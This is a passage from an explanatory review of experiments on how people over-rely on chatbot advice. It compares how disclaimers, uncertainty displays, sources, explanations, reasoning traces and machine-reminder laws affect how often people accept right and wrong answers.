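| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The disclaimer, the highlighting, and withholding the answer all reduced overreliance, but the last two also seem to have made people follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly increased the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed.

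It would be surprising if a general one-sentence disclaimer improved people's judgment that much, and the result may not hold up. The improvement in the ratio was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the disclaimer did not significantly raise people's final scores. LSAT questions have five options, and only 36% of first answers were right, so Bo and colleagues often counted people as overrelying when they switched from one wrong answer to another.

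The disclaimer also helped less with the jar estimates. People who saw it moved less far toward GPT-4o's number on average, but they were not significantly better at judging when to move. Withholding the final number had a larger effect, making people less likely to follow both good and bad advice. They moved toward estimates better than their own 67% of the time, down from 91% with plain advice, and toward worse ones 57% of the time, down from 85%. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

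Participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same warning for months may learn to ignore it.

People who saw the disclaimer rated the advice as less helpful than the plain-advice group did, but not as significantly less accurate. The researchers did not ask participants whether ChatGPT understood the questions. The experiment can't show whether a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is enough to protect people from the dangers of anthropomorphism, a question raised in a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog.

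### "I'm not sure" and other signs of doubt

Unlike a general disclaimer, an expression of uncertainty can single out doubtful answers. In an early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but"), participants had less confidence in the engine, agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as a statement that there is uncertainty, was less effective.

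This result complicates the idea that humanlike language encourages overreliance. "I'm not sure" is how a person would express doubt, and earlier survey research found that signs of self-reflection can make a language model seem more conscious. The same phrase might lead some people to see more of a mind in a chatbot yet accept fewer of its errors. First-person wording works better possibly because readers take it as a comment on this particular answer, whereas "there is uncertainty" could mean that doctors disagree. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) proposes basing models' expressions of doubt on people's, and lists anthropomorphism among the problems this raises.

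A chatbot's expressions of doubt help users decide which answers to trust only if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to carry them. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and says it is unsure about 20 of the 100. If 12 of those 20 are wrong, a user who rejects every doubtful answer avoids 12 errors and loses 8 right answers. If the chatbot expresses doubt at random, the same user avoids only 4 errors and loses 16 right answers, on average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty.

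Later researchers tried to show which parts of an answer were uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. Some saw no uncertainty information, and others saw one of three displays: a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

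None of the displays made people more accurate. Accuracy ranged from 62% with the bar to 66% with no display. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Acceptance rose from 83% to 89% for right answers and from 52% to 57% for wrong ones. (Another set of estimates in the paper puts acceptance of wrong answers without a display at 47%, which would make that increase larger.) With the bar, people accepted 77% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, but overall agreement did not differ significantly from agreement without a display.

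The diagram did not change agreement much either, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% of those who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. That would be a problem if the diagram's figures were wrong. The researchers deliberately kept answers on which the model was overconfident, because current methods often produce such answers.

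Highlighted words reduced reliance in Bo and colleagues' LSAT task but increased agreement here. The tasks and displays differed, and Bo and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer. Highlighting is also easy to misread, because it usually reflects the probability the model assigned to each word, not whether the statement is true. A model might split its probability between "large" and "big", then assign a high probability to a false number.

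Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant differences in participants' reported trust in the system or in how transparent they found it, but did not ask what participants believed about the system's mind. Steyvers and colleagues also found that participants did not choose better answers when the model's wording matched its confidence.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested reasons and links separately with 308 US adults. Participants answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictitious model, also named Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South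 Americans live in Brazil.

The last two columns of the table give the percentage of questions people would get right with a model as accurate as Theta and with one that is right 90% of the time, if the rates at which they accept right answers and wrong answers were the same for both models.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score, model 50% accurate | Score, model 90% accurate |
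|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points. They may also have increased acceptance of right answers, though this effect was smaller and less certain. The best design depends on how accurate the model is. Sources alone gave the highest score with Theta, but adding an explanation would be better with a model that is usually right, because people would accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones.

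Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source chose the correct answer 37% of the time and accepted Theta's mistake the other 63%. Those who didn't open one were correct 24% of the time. The gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose to check and those who didn't.

When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support, so a chatbot with poor sources could mislead people more than one that gives no sources.

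Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not add these contradictions deliberately, so something else about the three questions could explain the difference.

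None of Theta's explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of error in this experiment. Contradictions were not a reliable sign in Chen and colleagues' later experiment, where noticing them did not help people choose. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That would help only if a chatbot contradicts itself more when it is wrong.

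The 2025 experiment did not measure what participants thought of Theta in general. In a preliminary study, researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many took its explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea. One said ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find such text useful. Someone who mistakes an explanation for a record of the model's reasoning has a reason to think the model understood the question, but the main experiment did not test whether such people accept more errors.

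### Showing more of the evidence, or more answers

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer about academic research into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. In an experiment with 26 people, participants trusted the language model less when they used the interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance in a writing task did not change significantly. Learning the new interface may have taken time they could have spent editing. Some may also have trusted the model less but the interface more, which could have left their reliance about the same.

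An interface can also show that a model can answer the same question in several ways. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people, mostly graduate students, either one GPT-4 answer or ten answers to the same prompt. They expected the variety to make the model seem less like a person and more like a system that samples from probabilities. The study is one of the few interface experiments that measured both anthropomorphism and trust, and neither changed significantly. With 19 people, it could have detected only a large change.

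Some participants drew the opposite conclusion from the one the researchers intended. One thought that ten differing answers showed how much the model knew. Others took agreement among the answers as a sign that they were correct, which is risky because the same weakness in a model can produce the same mistake each time. In one logic puzzle, Clarissa has brothers and is the youngest in her family, so she must have an elder brother. But eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family and so cannot have one. Swoopes and colleagues did not test whether the display made people accept more or fewer wrong answers.

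### Watching the model reason

Some models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Most large developers show users a summary of the trace. A trace might help people find a mistake, or it might persuade them that the model has thought carefully.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge answers that the model DeepSeek R1 gave to eight difficult science and math problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

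| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They were as accurate overall as people who saw arguments on both sides (60% in each case). These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The researchers conclude the same about one-sided explanations, which did go with slightly more acceptance of wrong answers. But each rate comes from about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is around ten points, and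 none of the changes in acceptance of wrong answers is clear.

Participants accepted errors least often when they saw arguments on both sides. This might help because a model asked only to defend an answer will produce reasons even when the answer is wrong. Asking it for objections as well could reveal a flaw the user would have missed. But if the model invents weak objections to right answers as readily as it finds real ones to wrong answers, people will just doubt everything more. The idea deserves a test with several hundred participants.

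Participants' impressions of a trace mattered more than whether they saw one. When people found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they judged 87% of the answers correct, but only 56% of these judgments were accurate. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged 36% of the answers correct, and 67% of their judgments were accurate. Palod and colleagues suspect that familiar problem-solving language leads people to conclude that the model has reasoned well. That conclusion is similar to believing that a chatbot understands, but the researchers did not ask about that belief. People may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

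In *Watching AI Think* (2026), visible thinking affected how people perceived a chatbot in conversations about personal problems. Some participants saw thoughts that expressed emotional support, some saw thoughts that suggested expertise, and others saw none. Participants described the chatbot without visible thoughts as impersonal and lacking empathy, while expert-sounding thoughts made it seem more competent and trustworthy. The experiment did not test whether people accepted wrong advice.

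### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before the chatbot gives its own. This is a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept advice. According to Welzel and Vincent's *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such features reduced overreliance on AI but often lowered usability and satisfaction.

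That research came before ChatGPT, and the newer experiments do not isolate the effect of answering before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer first because they thought that showing the advice immediately could make overreliance look artificially high, so they had no comparison group that saw it immediately.

Answering before they see the chatbot's answer gives people something to compare it with. If the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, which is a reason to look again, but the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Participants in the population quiz also answered first, and they still switched almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right. On the LSAT questions, people's final answers were correct 46% of the time. If they had kept every correct first answer and taken every piece of correct advice, they would have reached 62%.

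Committing first could also cause underreliance if people become attached to their own answers. The risk is greatest for someone who knows little about the subject and uses a good chatbot. If the user is right 36% of the time and the chatbot 80%, a user who never changes an answer will get 44 fewer right in every 100 than one who always accepts the chatbot's. Committing first makes more sense when people know enough to judge a disagreement, as a doctor reading a scan might.

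Designers could instead encourage people to reflect after using the advice. Welzel and Vincent built a writing tool that shows how closely a person's text resembles the AI's suggestions. Four students tried it, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused. The experiment that led to the tool used only suggestions the researchers had checked, so it does not show whether the tool would help people catch errors.

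### Removing humanlike language

If humanlike language leads people to accept errors, removing it could reduce overreliance, but designers may be able to remove only some of it. *CompanionSim* (2026) argues that any chatbot behaves somewhat like a companion because it converses and responds, and cites a view that designers cannot eliminate its humanlike characteristics entirely. Models also don't always follow instructions about how to behave. When the researchers instructed models to show particular companion behaviors in 2,100 simulated conversations, an automated judge found the intended behavior in 84% of them. Instructions to avoid a behavior may sometimes fail too.

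The evidence does not support removing all such language. Replacing "I" with "the system" made no overall difference in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. A neutral tone looks more promising, since Yazan and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers from the neutral chatbot, though probably fewer right ones too. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the first person made expressions of doubt more effective, so removing every "I" might weaken a useful warning.

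None of these experiments tested the effect of removing only a chatbot's claims to have feelings. In the study of ten countries, most participants rated GPT-4o as conscious even though it had been instructed not to describe itself as humanlike. This shows that people can give high ratings without such claims, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the instruction affected the ratings.

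Researchers could test whether a chatbot's claims to have feelings affect overreliance by giving people identical advice with and without phrases such as "I care about you", then measuring how much they think the chatbot can feel and how often they accept incorrect advice. They should test factual questions and personal advice separately, since the results might differ.

### Reminders that it is a machine

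Some governments require companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human. WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee, names New York and California among the states asking for such reminders. The two state laws, as passed in 2025, and the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set different conditions for this disclosure.

| Law | Who must receive a notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | All users | At the start of a conversation, though not necessarily more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues |
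| California's Senate Bill 243 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion chatbot was human | No fixed interval |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Users the company knows are minors | By default, at least every three hours, along with a reminder to take a break |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious that it is an AI | By the first interaction, under a duty the Act scheduled to begin on August 2, 2026 |

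The EU rule and California's general rule are meant to prevent deception. New York's repeated notices also go to people who chose a companion app because it was an AI. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may do little for such people. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they also think reminders could worsen distress among already isolated users. A lonely person who has just described a bad day may take the notice as a reminder that no human is listening.

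Interviews support the claim that many users already know they are talking to an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' experiment also recognized it as an AI without being told. But in *Digital Companionship* (2025), one man admitted to "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although he knew it was an AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that this knowledge may not stop people from responding to a chatbot as if it had a humanlike mind.

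That is a poor reason to abandon reminders for everyone. Those participants were adults, and a young child or a person with dementia might not recognize a chatbot as easily. Even someone who knew at the start may lose track during a long role-play. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. A short notice at the beginning would inform people who are confused, with less risk of interrupting someone in distress.

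But people can accept that a chatbot is not human and still believe it is conscious. The users in the logs of delusional spirals who thought they were talking to a sentient AI could have agreed with every reminder that it was not human. These reminders also contain no information about whether the chatbot's medical advice is correct.

The evidence for and against reminders is mostly indirect. The two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. Jones and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect that reminders would have little effect on whether people accept factual advice, since mistaking a human adviser for an AI made little difference to whether people were persuaded. A direct test would randomly assign users of a companion app to receive reminders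 or not, follow them for several weeks, and measure distress, dependence and acceptance of bad advice. It should report results separately for children, if they take part, and for people who were confused about the chatbot at the start.

### Why behavior can improve when beliefs do not

The table compares each change with the plainer version in the same experiment. "Mind not measured" means the researchers did not ask whether people thought the chatbot had a mind.

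| Change | Beliefs about the chatbot | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer with every answer | Mind not measured; advice seemed less helpful but not clearly less accurate | Fewer on logic questions; unclear for estimates | No clear change |
| Uncertain words highlighted, after a first answer | Mind not measured; advice seemed less accurate | Fewer on logic questions | Possibly fewer |
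| Argument without the final answer | Mind not measured; advice seemed less helpful | Fewer | Fewer for estimates; unclear for logic |
| Doubt in the first person | Less confidence in the system | Fewer | Less agreement overall, but better accuracy |
| Uncertain words shaded, no first answer required | Mind not measured; no clear change in trust | Probably more | Probably more |
| Explanation | Not measured | More | More |
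| Sources | Not measured | Fewer | Possibly more |
| Contradictions in an explanation | Not measured | Fewer | Not measured in the same experiment |
| Full reasoning trace | Mind not measured | No clear change | Probably more |
| Arguments for and against | Mind not measured | Possibly fewer | Possibly more |
| Evidence for each claim | Less trust; mind not measured | Not measured separately; no clear change in reliance | Not measured separately |
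| Ten answers instead of one | No clear change in anthropomorphism or trust | Not measured | Not measured |
| Answering first | Not measured | Not tested separately with chatbots | Not tested separately with chatbots |
| Neutral tone instead of a warm one | Less warmth; mind not measured | Probably fewer | Possibly fewer |
| Removing claims to feelings | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
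| Reminder that it is a machine | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The best evidence is for showing sources, which reduces how often people accept wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Sources can do this without changing a user's general opinion of the chatbot, because they help the user judge a particular answer. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time. Sources contradict 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the user opens a source and it contradicts the answer, the chance that the answer is right falls to 25% by Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 90%. The user can reject a contradicted answer and still believe that the chatbot understands the subject and is right 80% of the time.

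An interface can also change how much effort checking takes. Someone who suspects an error but wouldn't spend ten minutes finding a reliable page may still check if a link to the relevant paragraph is beside the answer. Making checks quicker addresses people's wish to save time, one of the influences on reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish from trust.

The same reasoning explains why a change in belief may not change behavior. PaperTrail's users trusted the language model less but had limited time to learn the interface and edit their text. Someone who has lost confidence in a chatbot may still use its answer if a deadline is near and they have no better answer.
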